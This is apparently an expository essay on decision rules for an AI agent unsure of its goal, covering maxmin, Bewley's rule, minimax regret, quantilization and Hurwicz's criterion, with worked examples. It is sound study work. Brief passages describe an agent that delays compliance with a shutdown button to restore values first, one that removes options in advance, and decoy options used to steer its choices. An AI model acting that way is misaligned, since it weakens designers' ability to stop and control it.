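Investors can behave in the same way. In *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, Dow and Werlang (1992) found a range of prices at which an uncertainty-averse investor neither buys an asset nor sells it short. *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang* (Chateauneuf and Ventura, 2009) repeats an example with an asset that pays 1 in a bad state and 3 in a good one. If the probability of the good state lies between 0.4 and 0.7, the expected payoff lies between 1.8 and 2.4. The investor buys below 1.8, sells short above 2.4 and does neither in between.

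Ordinary risk doesn't have this effect. In the model that Epstein and Schneider use, an investor who knows the probabilities takes some position in an asset unless its expected premium over a safe one is exactly zero. More risk makes the position smaller but never removes it. If the investor knows only that the premium lies in some interval around an estimate, she stays out whenever the interval includes zero, and small changes in the estimate don't bring her back. Likewise, the agent with weights from 0.2 to 0.8 still holds if the gain from working rises from 3 to 3.9.

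### Unanimity and the status quo

Maxmin ranks every pair of acts, but the rule in Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) leaves many pairs unranked, because one act is better than another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. An agent that chose freely among unranked acts could make a series of choices that contradict one another. *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000) explains that Bewley prevents this by adding an inertia assumption, which keeps the agent at the status quo unless some alternative is better under every distribution.

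In the corridor, the two rules agree as long as holding is the status quo. With weights from 0.2 to 0.8, working averages between −0.2 and 2.2, so it beats holding under some weights but not others, and Bewley's agent keeps holding. The rules differ if the agent is already working. Bewley's agent carries on, because stopping isn't better under every weight either. A maxmin agent stops, because a sure 0 beats a worst average of −0.2. Bewley's rule favours the status quo, whereas maxmin favours options with a certain value. Setting every translation to zero at the status quo removes the difference, since the status quo is then the certain option.

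Gilboa and colleagues connect the two rules through two kinds of preference. A preference is *objectively rational* if the chooser can convince others that she is right, and *subjectively rational* if others can't convince her that she is wrong. The first kind may leave gaps, but the second has to cover every choice she may face. They then link the two with a pair of conditions:

- Consistency: whatever is objectively rational is also subjectively rational.
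- Caution: if an uncertain act isn't provably at least as good as a sure outcome, the chooser finds the sure outcome at least as good.

Given some standard axioms, these conditions hold exactly when the objective preferences follow Bewley's unanimity rule and the subjective ones follow maxmin, with the same set of distributions for both. Maxmin is then a way to compare options that unanimity leaves unranked.

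This result depends mainly on caution, which the paper calls "a much more demanding assumption" than consistency. Without caution, the subjective preferences may use a smaller set of distributions. If they also satisfy full independence, the set contains only one distribution, and the chooser averages. So an agent that averages with any weight between 0.2 and 0.8 never contradicts a verdict on which all those weights agree. A designer who accepts unanimity as the standard of proof has no reason to prefer maxmin to averaging unless they also want the agent to favour sure outcomes.

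The combination can also lead an agent to abandon its own plans. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) considers a group of experts who follow unanimity where they agree and maxmin where they don't, and who expect to learn something tomorrow. A version of Ellsberg's urn with three translations shows the problem. Translation 1 has weight 1/3, translation 2 may have any weight strictly between 0 and 2/3, and translation 3 has the rest. Act A yields 1 under translations 1 and 3, and act B yields 1 under translations 2 and 3.

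Act B has an expected payoff of exactly 2/3, while act A's may be barely above 1/3, so the agent plans to choose B. If it then learns that translation 3 is wrong, A's worst case is still about 1/3 but B's worst case falls to nearly 0, so it switches to A. If it instead learns that translation 3 is right, the two acts are equally good. The agent could therefore have foreseen that it would have no reason to prefer B later.

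Bastianello and colleagues restore consistency by enlarging the set, combining every candidate view of what tomorrow's news will be with every candidate view of what follows from each piece of news. In the example, the agent then prefers A from the start. But the enlarged set no longer fixes translation 1's weight at exactly 1/3, and a larger set gives the agent more occasions to hold.

### When the data make no difference

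An agent might hope to escape from inaction by gathering evidence about which translation is right. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that under a simple condition maxmin makes the evidence useless. Their policy maker sees some noisy data and then decides what share of a population should get a new policy, much as the agent in the corridor decides what share of its time to work. Let $W(0,\theta)$ be welfare under the status quo in state $\theta$, and let $U(\theta)$ be the gain from the new policy in that state. The condition is that at least one state has $U(\theta)\le 0$ and that

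$$\inf_{\theta}W(0,\theta)=\inf_{\theta:\,U(\theta)\le 0}W(0,\theta).$$

In words, the condition is that the status quo's worst possible outcome can occur in a state where the new policy doesn't help. If so, keeping the status quo whatever the data show is an optimal maxmin rule.

The proof starts from the fact that a decision rule's worst case over all states can't be better than its worst case over the states where the new policy doesn't help. In those states, no rule does better than the status quo. The right-hand side of the condition is therefore an upper bound on what any rule can guarantee, and the status quo reaches it when the condition holds.

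The corridor meets the condition because holding is worth 0 under both translations. Suppose the agent receives a free signal that identifies the correct translation 99 percent of the time. If the agent works only when the signal favours translation 1, it can expect 2.97 under translation 1 and −0.01 under translation 2. Holding guarantees 0, so the maxmin agent ignores the signal and holds. If the agent instead uses a set of weights from 0.2 to 0.8, following the signal has a worst average of 0.586 in this case, so the agent follows it.

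The condition fails where the status quo is at its worst exactly when the new policy would help, as with a disease that is fatal unless a new drug works. Nor does the theorem make the status quo the only optimal choice. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that when both options have unknown and possibly unlimited downsides, the typical result is that every decision rule is maxmin optimal. The criterion then gives no guidance at all. (Maxmin doesn't make all information worthless, and Jessica Taylor has an example in which an agent uses it to learn its goal.)

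### An agent that does no worse than shutting down

Taylor's convention of setting the status quo to zero belongs to a design for an AI with little impact on the world. The agent has a set $V$ of candidate utility functions and some initial observations $O$, and it chooses the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{v\in V}\,E[v\mid O,\pi].$$

The status quo is what the agent expects to happen if it shuts down at once. Shutting down scores 0 under every candidate, so the policy the agent chooses must also score at least 0 under every candidate. If the true goal is one of the candidates, the agent therefore does no worse by that goal, in expectation, than if it had never run.

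The guarantee depends on what the agent knows. A plan can look harmless given the agent's observations but harmful given its designers' observations, so Taylor wants the agent to have all the information they have. That would be hard to arrange, because people can't write down everything they know. The zero point is also hard to calculate, since it depends on what people would do after a shutdown, including what other AI systems they might build.

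Maxmin provides this guarantee, but it paralyzes the agent when the candidates conflict. If $V$ contains both some function $v$ and its negative $-v$, the agent can't raise either without lowering the other, and it may have nothing left to do except shut down. The corridor example shows that the two translations don't have to be exact opposites for this to happen, as long as they disagree about whether work is good.

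To let the agent do something useful, Taylor adds a small term for a preferred goal $u$:

$$\max_{\pi}\left(\varepsilon\,E[u\mid O,\pi,u]+\min_{v\in V}E[v\mid O,\pi,v]\right).$$

Here the expectations also depend on which goal is correct, because that may affect what the agent observes. If $u$ also scores 0 at shutdown, shutting down scores 0 overall, so the chosen policy must score at least 0. The worst loss to any candidate is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ times the preferred goal's expected gain. With translation 1 as the preferred goal in the corridor, full-time work scores $3\varepsilon-1$, and the agent works if $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1/3. In general, the agent prefers a policy to shutdown only if the preferred goal's expected gain is more than $1/\varepsilon$ times the worst loss, which is 10 times when $\varepsilon=0.1$.

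The extra term creates a new problem if the designers want to be able to turn the agent off. Suppose the agent lowers the value of some candidates while pursuing $u$, then takes the press of a shutdown button as evidence that $u$ was wrong. Its best next step may be to raise their values again before it stops. Taylor considers this potentially quite dangerous, since the designers would have to trust the agent's calculations when they want it to do nothing.

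### Infrafunctions and the value of randomising

AI safety researchers have formalized the worst case over a set of utility functions as an *infrafunction*, which gives a lottery the lowest expected utility that any function in the set assigns to it. A minimum of linear functions is concave, so a mixture of two lotteries scores at least the weighted average of their separate scores. Conversely, under mild technical conditions, any concave way of scoring lotteries is a worst case over some set of utility functions.

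This concavity can give an agent a reason to randomise. An expected utility maximiser never has such a reason, because a random choice is optimal for it only if every act it might select is optimal. Some safety proposals rely on randomised behaviour, but an expected utility maximiser would have an incentive to rewrite itself to remove any randomness that led to inferior acts.

A maxmin agent that must choose one of the two mirrored jobs for the whole period does best by tossing a coin. The toss has an expected utility of 1 under either translation, while each job alone has a worst case of −1. The averaging agent values the toss and each job at 1.

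If the coin lands heads and the agent must do the first job, that job again has a worst case of −1, and holding looks better. Infrafunctions solve this with an updating rule that also counts what each utility function would have received had the coin landed tails, weighting each outcome by half. Carrying on with the first job then scores $\tfrac12(3)+\tfrac12(-1)=1$ under translation 1 and $\tfrac12(-1)+\tfrac12(3)=1$ under translation 2. Holding after heads scores −0.5 and 1.5, so its worst case is lower and the agent keeps to its plan. A theorem shows that an agent that updates this way never expects to do better by adopting a different goal. The drawback is that its choices depend on what it would have done in situations that never arose.

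Infrafunctions also explain a cautious method called quantilization. A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution over acts, such as the acts a person might take, and picks at random from the top few percent as ranked by its utility function. This is the best policy for an agent that knows only that the average size of the error in its utility function, over the reference distribution, is at most some $\varepsilon$.

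Suppose the reference distribution covers 100 equally likely acts and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. In the worst case, all the error falls on one act and lowers its true utility by 1. An agent that always takes the act with the highest apparent utility could lose 1, but one that picks at random from the top ten can lose at most 0.1 on average. If the designers could instead bound the error on every act separately, picking at random would bring no benefit, and the agent should take the act with the highest apparent utility.

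### Losses that can't be undone

Maxmin is easiest to defend where a mistake would be catastrophic or permanent. Bastianello and colleagues treat it as a form of the precautionary principle, which several authors recommend when uncertainty is high and some scenarios are catastrophic. If the loss from working rises to 1,000 and the gain stays at 3, an averaging agent works only if its weight on translation 1 exceeds 1,000/1,003, or about 0.997. It would work at 0.998 and hold at 0.996, and no one could justify a weight that precisely. A maxmin agent holds without having to pick an exact weight.

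This supports using a set of weights more than applying maxmin to the bare translations. An agent with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 also refuses to risk 1,000 to gain 3, but it still works at the corridor's original odds. The bare version adds protection only for designers who won't trust any lower limit above zero on a translation's weight, and it makes the agent give up every ambiguous project, however small the possible loss.

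Permanence strengthens the case in a different way. Suppose that starting work commits the agent for ten periods, so the total is +30 under translation 1 and −10 under translation 2. If it waits one period and the designers then tell it which translation is right, it gets 27 or 0. Averaging also favours waiting here, by 13.5 to 10. But the designers might stay silent, in which case the averaging agent commits for the remaining nine periods and averages 9. It therefore waits only if it puts the chance of an answer above 2/9. A maxmin agent waits whatever that chance is, which is an advantage if nobody can estimate it. If no answer comes, however, it waits for all ten periods, forgoing 30 if translation 1 is right.

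Holding can also do permanent damage. If the middle cell is open for only one period, an agent that holds gives up 3 for good under translation 1. The maxmin agent still holds, because a forgone gain doesn't count as a loss in its score.

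## Minimax regret: limiting the loss under every translation

In 1951 Leonard Savage proposed a rule that, unlike the worst-case rule, counts a forgone gain as a loss. He complained that the worst-case rule can lead people to ignore any amount of relevant evidence, and called it "ultra-pessimistic" in a passage that Manski quotes in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*.

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) illustrates his rule with a person who sees a coin tossed $n$ times and must then state a probability $\hat p$ of heads on the next toss. The person pays a fine of $(1-\hat p)^2$ if the coin lands heads and $\hat p^2$ if it lands tails. If the true probability is $p$, the expected fine is $(\hat p-p)^2+p(1-p)$. The choice of $\hat p$ doesn't affect the second term, which is largest for a fair coin. A maxmin chooser therefore plans for a fair coin and answers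 one half, even after a thousand heads in a row. Savage's rule subtracts the unavoidable second term, leaving only $(\hat p-p)^2$, so the answer it recommends depends on the tosses.

### Balancing two regrets

Savage's criterion has three steps:

1. Under each translation, find the utility of the best available act.
2. Subtract each act's utility under that translation from this best value to get its regret.
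3. Choose the act whose largest regret is smallest.

If $A$ is the set of available acts and $u_i(f)$ is the expected utility of act $f$ under translation $i$, the agent solves

$$\min_{f\in A}\,\max_i\left[\max_{g\in A}u_i(g)-u_i(f)\right].$$

Take any gain $G$ and loss $L$ per unit of time. Full-time work is best under translation 1, so an agent that works a share $x$ of the time has a regret of $G(1-x)$ there. Holding is best under translation 2, where the agent's regret is $Lx$. As $x$ rises, one regret falls and the other grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

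$$G(1-x)=Lx\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x=\frac{G}{G+L}.$$

In the corridor decision this gives $x=0.75$, with a worst-case regret of 0.75, compared with 1 for averaging and 3 for maxmin. With equal weights the agent averages 0.75 when it could have averaged 1, so its average shortfall is 0.25.

When the gain and loss are both positive, the formula gives an $x$ between 0 and 1, so the agent always works some of the time but never full-time. If the ratio of gain to loss is 1 to 100, it works about 1 percent of the time. The worst-case regret is $GL/(G+L)$, which is always less than the smaller of $G$ and $L$. With a gain of a million and a loss of 1, the agent's regret is therefore always less than 1, whereas under maxmin it would not work at all.

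Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, derives the same answer and sees an advantage over rules such as smooth ambiguity. When the gain and the loss both double, an agent using such a rule works half as much and forgoes more under translation 1 than before. The minimax regret agent still works three quarters of the time.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, tested the rule on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost gave an expected cost of 0.343, and minimax regret gave 0.329. Choosing the option with the lowest average cost gave 0.325, the lowest possible figure. So in problems of this kind, minimax regret does only slightly worse on average than the best possible rule.

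### A status quo and an innovation

Economists already recommend this formula for public policy. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, considers a planner who must divide a population between a status quo treatment A and an innovation B. The planner knows from experience that A yields welfare $W(A)$, but knows only that B yields something between $L(B)$ and $U(B)$. If B is better, the planner loses up to $U(B)-W(A)$ for each person left on A. If B is worse, the loss is up to $W(A)-L(B)$ for each person moved to it. Balancing the two gives the share that should receive B:

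$$\frac{U(B)-W(A)}{U(B)-L(B)}.$$

In the corridor, holding is the status quo, worth 0, and work is an innovation worth between −1 and 3, so the share given to work is again 3/4.

Manski's example is a summer programme that prepares pupils for high school. Without it, pupils complete 2.7 of the four high school grades on average. At first, the planner knows nothing about the programme, so the average with it could be anything from 0 to 4. Each year, the planner then learns how many of the first participants have passed another grade.

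| Years of evidence | Possible average with the programme | Share of new pupils enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1 |

A maxmin planner would enrol nobody at the start, since the worst possible average is 0. A planner who took the midpoint of the range as her estimate would also enrol nobody, unless she valued what she would learn. The programme would then produce no evidence, so the planner would never discover that it helps.

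The agent in the corridor doesn't get this second benefit. Enrolling pupils shows what the programme does, but more work in the middle cell won't show what that work is worth. Evidence about that has to come from elsewhere, such as its designers. (Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier have used minimax regret to decide which questions to ask a user whose reward function is only partly known.)

Manski also objects to the common practice of putting the burden of proof on the innovation, because he sees no intrinsic reason to treat one kind of error as worse than the other. An AI's designers may have such a reason if they suspect that the list of translations leaves out a serious harm. The regrets calculated from that list may then understate the risk of acting, so a bias toward holding makes more sense.

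### Doing three quarters of something

An agent can carry out $x=0.75$ by dividing its time or budget, or by handling three quarters of a batch of similar cases one way and the rest another. This works only if the value of the job grows in proportion to the share done, unlike a bridge, which has no value until it is finished.

Manski illustrates splitting cases between options with x-pox, an imaginary disease that kills everyone who goes untreated. Doctors know that one of two treatments works, but not which, and giving a patient both is fatal. A health agency that gives each treatment to half the population will certainly save half, whereas giving everyone the same treatment will save everyone or no one. Minimax regret favours the split, though Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy. Splitting is impossible with a single patient. It also doesn't help with carbon emissions,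 because a government can set different rules for different firms but they all share one climate.

If the job is indivisible, the agent can randomise, working for the whole period with probability 0.75. Montiel Olea and colleagues use the same mathematics for a randomised decision as for a share of a population. The expected regret is 0.75 under either translation, as before. But after the draw, the agent may lose 3 by holding when translation 1 is correct, or lose 1 by working when translation 2 is correct. The agent also has to be bound by the draw. If it draws "hold" and then reconsiders, it will want to work or draw again, because holding has a maximum regret of 3 and working has a maximum regret of only 1.

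Without randomisation, the choice is all or nothing. Holding has a largest regret of $G$ and working has a largest regret of $L$, so the agent works whenever $G$ exceeds $L$, just as it would if it averaged with equal weights. Minimax regret therefore permits some action at any odds above zero if the job can be divided, but only at odds above 1 to 1 if it can't.

### The few translations that decide

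Minimax regret needs no weights, but it depends heavily on which translations are on the list. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a planner has to set $n$ continuous quantities, then under mild conditions at most $n+1$ scenarios determine the answer. In the corridor, the agent sets only the share of time it works, so at most two translations determine the answer. If the agent finds 98 more translations that all agree with translation 1, it still works 0.75 of the time. If it then finds one under which work yields −9, it works only 0.25 of the time. Anderson and Zachary conclude that the rule often replaces arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

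That seems a serious problem for an agent that generates its own translations, since one far-fetched candidate could determine what it does. Using a set of weights is a partial remedy. *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (Hayashi, 2008) gives axioms for a version of the rule that minimises the largest *expected* regret over a set of probability distributions. In the original corridor decision, an agent using this rule works full time if the weights on translation 1 range from 0.3 to 0.7. If they range from 0.2 to 0.8, it works 0.75 of the time, whereas a maxmin agent holds. An agent that averages switches from holding to working at a weight of 1/4. The regret-minimising agent makes the same choice as the averaging agent if the whole set lies on one side of 1/4, and otherwise divides its time between working and holding.

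Savage himself reports a case where the rule gives up too much elsewhere to reduce the largest regret. A statistician estimates an unknown proportion from 100,000 observations, and the loss is the squared error. The obvious estimate is the observed frequency, but the minimax estimate is slightly closer to one half. Its expected loss is at most 0.64 percent lower, when the true proportion is one half. When the true proportion is 0.6, its expected loss is 3.5 percent higher, and the gap widens as the proportion moves further from one half. Savage accepts this as a valid objection and concludes that the rule is at best a rule of thumb.

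### An overhaul the agent never carries out

Herman Chernoff raised a different objection in 1954. Under minimax regret, adding an option that the agent doesn't choose can still change its decision. Suppose the agent must either hold or work full time, and can neither mix the two nor randomise. It chooses to work, because its largest regret is 1 if it works and 3 if it holds. Now add a third option, an overhaul of the whole corridor, which yields −20 under translation 1 and 12 under translation 2.

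| Act | Translation 1 | Translation 2 | Largest regret without the overhaul | Largest regret with the overhaul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding | 0 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Working | 3 | −1 | 1 | 13 |
| Overhaul | −20 | 12 | not available | 23 |

The agent rejects the overhaul, which has by far the largest regret. But having it as an option raises the best achievable utility under translation 2 from 0 to 12, which adds 12 to the regret of both working and holding under that translation. Both acts now have their largest regret under translation 2, where holding is better than working, so the agent holds.

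This violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that adding an option shouldn't change the choice unless the agent takes the new option. Averaging with equal weights scores the three acts at 0, 1 and −4, so it recommends work with or without the overhaul. Maxmin recommends holding in both cases. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that maxmin ranks any two acts the same way whatever else is available, whereas a regret minimiser's ranking can change with the other options.

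If the agent can divide its time, the result is arguably worse. It spends about 36 percent of its time on the overhaul and the rest on work. Its largest regret is about 8.3, lower than any single act could achieve, but its average utility is −0.81, whereas work alone would average 1.

Savage compares the violation to telling a butcher that, since he has geese, you'll take a duck instead of a chicken. He finds the same pattern quite natural in a group. A banquet committee about to order chicken might learn that goose is available and compromise on duck. But the agent, unlike a committee, doesn't have several members to satisfy.

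People can exploit this weakness. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the unique best in at least one scenario, adding a suitable option can make it the minimax regret choice. Britain's National Grid uses the rule to decide which network projects to start, and a firm that proposes projects might profit from submitting one it doesn't expect to be chosen. Similarly, anyone who can add to an agent's list of options may be able to steer its choice even if it doesn't take the option they added. Measuring regret against the median option rather than the best one blocks this trick, since one extreme option has little effect on the median.

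### Cycles and abandoned plans

When the agent compares acts two at a time, its preferences can also go in a circle. Take three acts and three translations:

| Act | Translation 1 | Translation 2 | Translation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 3 |

When the choice is between A and B, the largest regret is 2 for A and 3 for B, so the agent takes A. Likewise, it takes B over C, and C over A. An agent that would pay a little for each exchange could pay three times and end up with the act it started with. Anderson and Zachary give a similar example. Two translations can't produce such a cycle, because the choice between any two acts then always agrees with averaging the translations with equal weights.

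The answer can also depend on whether the agent makes its decisions separately or together. Anderson and Zachary describe two identical projects, where neither project's cost depends on whether the other goes ahead. In one scenario, each project costs 3 if it goes ahead and nothing if it doesn't. In the other, each costs nothing if it goes ahead and 4 if it doesn't. A planner who considers the projects one at a time approves both, because the largest regret is 3 for approving a project and 4 for rejecting it. If she considers them together, the largest regret is 8 for doing neither, 6 for doing both and 4 for doing just one, so she approves only one.

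Over time, menu dependence can make an agent abandon its plans. Suppose the overhaul is available only today. After comparing all three acts, the agent passes up the overhaul and plans to hold. Tomorrow it can only hold or work, and it works. Hayashi gives an example with this structure and another in which new information also arrives. In the second, an investor plans to keep a stock and sell it if the price falls in the first period. When the price does fall, she can no longer sell at the original price, so she no longer compares her options with that one. Her largest regret is now 11 if she sells and 9 if she keeps the stock, so she keeps it.

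Hayashi proves that no variant of the rule avoids this conflict entirely, because full consistency over time requires choices that don't depend on the menu. A sophisticated agent could predict its later choices and plan around them. That might be unwelcome in an AI, since one way to plan around a later choice is to remove the options in advance.

### What the axioms defend

Hayashi nevertheless defends menu dependence. A chooser who worries about being wrong has to ask what the right choice would have been, and that can only be an option that was available. On this view, learning of the overhaul is relevant because it tells the agent that much more is at stake if translation 2 is correct.

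This explains why regrets change with the menu, but it doesn't justify the switch to holding. Working instead of holding still gains 3 under translation 1 and loses 1 under translation 2. The loss of 1 now determines the choice only because it adds to a shortfall of 12 that the agent incurs either way. One could defend the switch if losses matter more as they accumulate, but the utilities should already reflect any such effect.

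Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats failures of independence as the behavioural sign that a chooser perceives ambiguity. He limits these failures with an axiom called *independence of never strictly optimal alternatives*, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) adopts. It says that if, in every state, some existing option is at least as good as a new one, adding the new one can't change the choice unless the agent takes it. The overhaul affects the choice only because it is the best act under translation 2. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that the axiom rules out the decoy effect, in which people are drawn to an option because a clearly inferior version of it is also on offer.

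Unlike maxmin, minimax regret satisfies the independence axiom about mixing gambles, but its ranking of two acts can depend on which other acts are available. Anderson and Zachary show that, with at least three options, any rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives is equivalent to averaging with some set of probabilities. An agent with no weights it can trust must therefore accept menu dependence to limit regret. Its designers can reduce the harm by fixing the menu in advance and leaving out options the agent must never take.

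### Many rules with the same worst case

Even with a fixed menu, minimax regret may not determine exactly what the agent should do. Montiel Olea and colleagues study a policy maker who has an estimate, with standard error $\sigma$, of a policy's effect in a neighbouring country and knows only that the effect at home differs from the effect there by at most $k$. If $k$ is less than about $1.25\sigma$, the estimate is informative enough that only one rule is optimal. With data from a single neighbour, that rule is to adopt the policy if the estimate is positive.

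If $k$ is larger, infinitely many rules achieve the smallest worst-case regret, as their Theorem 3 shows for a broader class of problems with symmetric and linear structure. The theorem also shows that if such a rule bases its decision on the best single summary of the data and never acts less when that summary improves, it must sometimes recommend partial or randomised adoption, so a simple cutoff on that summary isn't optimal.

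Two of the optimal rules show how much the advice can vary. In one, the share receiving the policy follows a smooth S-shaped curve that never quite reaches 0 or 1. The other rises in a straight line and then stops:

$$x(Y)=\begin{cases}0 & Y<-\rho\\ (Y+\rho)/2\rho & -\rho\le Y\le\rho\\ 1 & Y>\rho\end{cases}$$

Here $Y$ is the estimate and $\rho$ is a constant slightly below $k$. In an applied example, $k=18.75$ and $\sigma=3.9$. With those values and an estimate of 20, everyone gets the policy under the straight-line rule, and about 92 percent get it under the curved rule. Any blend of the two rules is also optimal, so there are infinitely many optimal rules.

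Theorem 4 gives a way to choose among the optimal rules. Of those that are symmetric, never fall as the evidence improves and change fastest near zero, the straight-line rule randomises over the narrowest range of data. It randomises only when the estimated range for the effect at home, $Y-k$ to $Y+k$, includes both gains and losses. In this example, it becomes Manski's allocation as the noise disappears. In the applied example, it also has a lower worst-case regret than the curved rule for almost every true effect in the neighbouring country.

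For an agent that receives noisy hints about its goal, several different rules can therefore minimise worst-case regret. Designers who dislike randomised behaviour could break the tie by choosing the rule that randomises least.

### Where success is clear-cut

Minimax regret has its strongest guarantee in problems where outcomes divide cleanly into success and failure. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, train agents in automatically generated environments such as mazes. If a generator looks for the mazes where the agent scores worst, it builds mazes that nobody can solve. Their generator looks for high regret instead, which it estimates by comparing the agent with a second agent in the same maze. An impossible maze then earns the generator nothing, because both agents fail. (Researchers have since tried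 regret-based training against goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal.)

Their theorem has three conditions:

- Every achievable reward counts as either a success or a failure, and every success is worth more than every failure.
- The gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of rewards within either class.
- Some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible.

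Minimax regret then chooses a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. This is because the policy in the third condition never falls short of the best result by more than the spread within a class. A policy that fails where it could have succeeded falls short by at least the gap, which is larger.

The argument uses only payoffs, so it also applies to translations. Suppose successes are worth 10 to 11 and failures 0 to 1. Act A yields 10 under translations 1 and 2 but 0 under translation 3, where nothing can succeed. Act B yields 0.5 under all three. Minimax regret picks A, but maxmin picks B because its worst value is 0.5 rather than 0. Choosing B gives up success under translations 1 and 2 to gain only 0.5 under translation 3.

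Averaging can fail in a different way. Suppose there are 20 equally weighted translations, and A yields 10 under every one, while C yields 0 under the first and 11 under the rest. Averaging picks C, which has the higher average of 10.45, even though C fails completely under one translation and yields only 1 more than A under the others. Minimax regret again picks A, because A's largest regret is 1 and C's is 10.

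The corridor decision doesn't meet the third condition, because no act is right under both translations. The theorem would apply if the agent could walk to new cell 4, which is worth +3 under either translation. The theorem therefore guarantees that an agent won't miss a policy that satisfies every translation, but it doesn't resolve a real conflict between them.

Such conflicts can also affect decisions where the translations agree. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but have the goal on opposite sides. Reaching the goal earns 1 and missing it earns −1, so the agent can do no better than guess, and its regret is 1. The other mazes are solvable, and solving one earns 0.9. An agent that fails all of them has a regret of at most 0.9 there, which is below its worst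 case of 1. Minimax regret therefore doesn't favor an agent that solves them over one that fails, and a maze generator that selects for high regret stops showing them to the agent.

The same thing could happen to the agent with two translations. Suppose it may be either in the corridor or in a room with a job worth 0.5 under both translations, and it can tell which. Its regret in the corridor is at least 0.75. If it does nothing in the room, its regret there is 0.5, which doesn't raise the maximum, so minimax regret allows it to ignore a job worth doing under both translations.

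Beukman and colleagues fix this by applying the rule in stages. The agent first finds a minimax regret policy and keeps that policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the highest-regret environments. It then minimises the largest regret over the remaining environments, and repeats this until it has covered them all. They prove that each stage preserves the original guarantee and never increases the largest regret among the environments still to be covered. In the example, the agent would work 0.75 of the time in the corridor and then take the job in the room. However, the method can improve behaviour only in situations the agent can tell apart from the earlier ones. If the room looked just like the corridor, the agent would have to behave the same way in both.

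## Alpha-maxmin: weighing the worst translation against the best

Savage's regret rule was one response to the pessimism of the worst-case rule. In the same year, 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed another, which gives an act some credit for its best outcome as well. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains, he had in mind a chooser whose evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. The chooser picks a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and gives each act $f$ the score

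$$H(f)=\alpha\,\min_i u_i(f)+(1-\alpha)\,\max_i u_i(f).$$

Alpha is the weight on the worst case, so an agent uses maxmin when alpha is 1 and considers only the best case when alpha is 0. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* calls it the pessimism index. Some authors reverse the convention, and confusing the two would turn a very cautious agent into a very reckless one. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism* applies the chosen number to the best case. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) puts alpha on the worst case in its prose but on the best case in its formula. Xia (2020), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, has a similar inconsistency between two lines of one equation.

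Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004), in *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, gave axioms for a version that uses a set of probability distributions. With a set $C$ of weights $w$ on translation 1, let $E_w(f)=w\,u_1(f)+(1-w)\,u_2(f)$. The score is then

$$V(f)=\alpha\,\min_{w\in C}E_w(f)+(1-\alpha)\,\max_{w\in C}E_w(f).$$

If $C$ contains every weight from 0 to 1, this is Hurwicz's original criterion.

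### All or nothing at 0.75

In the corridor decision, working a share $x$ of the time yields $-x$ at worst and $3x$ at best, so its score is

$$-\alpha x+3(1-\alpha)x=x(3-4\alpha).$$

The agent works full time if $\alpha$ is below 0.75 and holds if it is above. For a gain of $G$ and a loss of $L$, the threshold is $G/(G+L)$. Equivalently, the agent works only if $G/L$ exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$.

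| Alpha | Choice of $x$ | Worst-case regret | Average shortfall | Works if the odds exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.33 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | never works |

Raising alpha from 0.74 to 0.76 takes the agent from full-time work to none and triples its worst-case regret. As under maxmin, the jump comes from certainty independence, which makes the score proportional to $x$.

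The threshold $G/(G+L)$ is also the share of time that a minimax regret agent works. If designers drew alpha uniformly between 0 and 1, their agent would work with probability 0.75, but it would still work either all the time or not at all.

### A weight that changes with the act

Suppose the weight on translation 1 may lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Full-time work then averages between −0.2 and 2.2, and its score is $2.2-2.4\alpha$. An averaging agent would give it the same score if it put a weight of

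$$0.2\alpha+0.8(1-\alpha)=0.8-0.6\alpha$$

on translation 1. Xia's paper describes such a calculation as a game between two selves. In the corridor, the optimistic self picks the weight of 0.8 because it makes work look best, the pessimistic self picks 0.2, and alpha determines how much each choice counts. An averaging agent works if its weight on translation 1 exceeds 1/4, so this agent works if alpha is below 11/12, or about 0.92. If the weights range only from 0.3 to 0.7, it works whatever alpha is.

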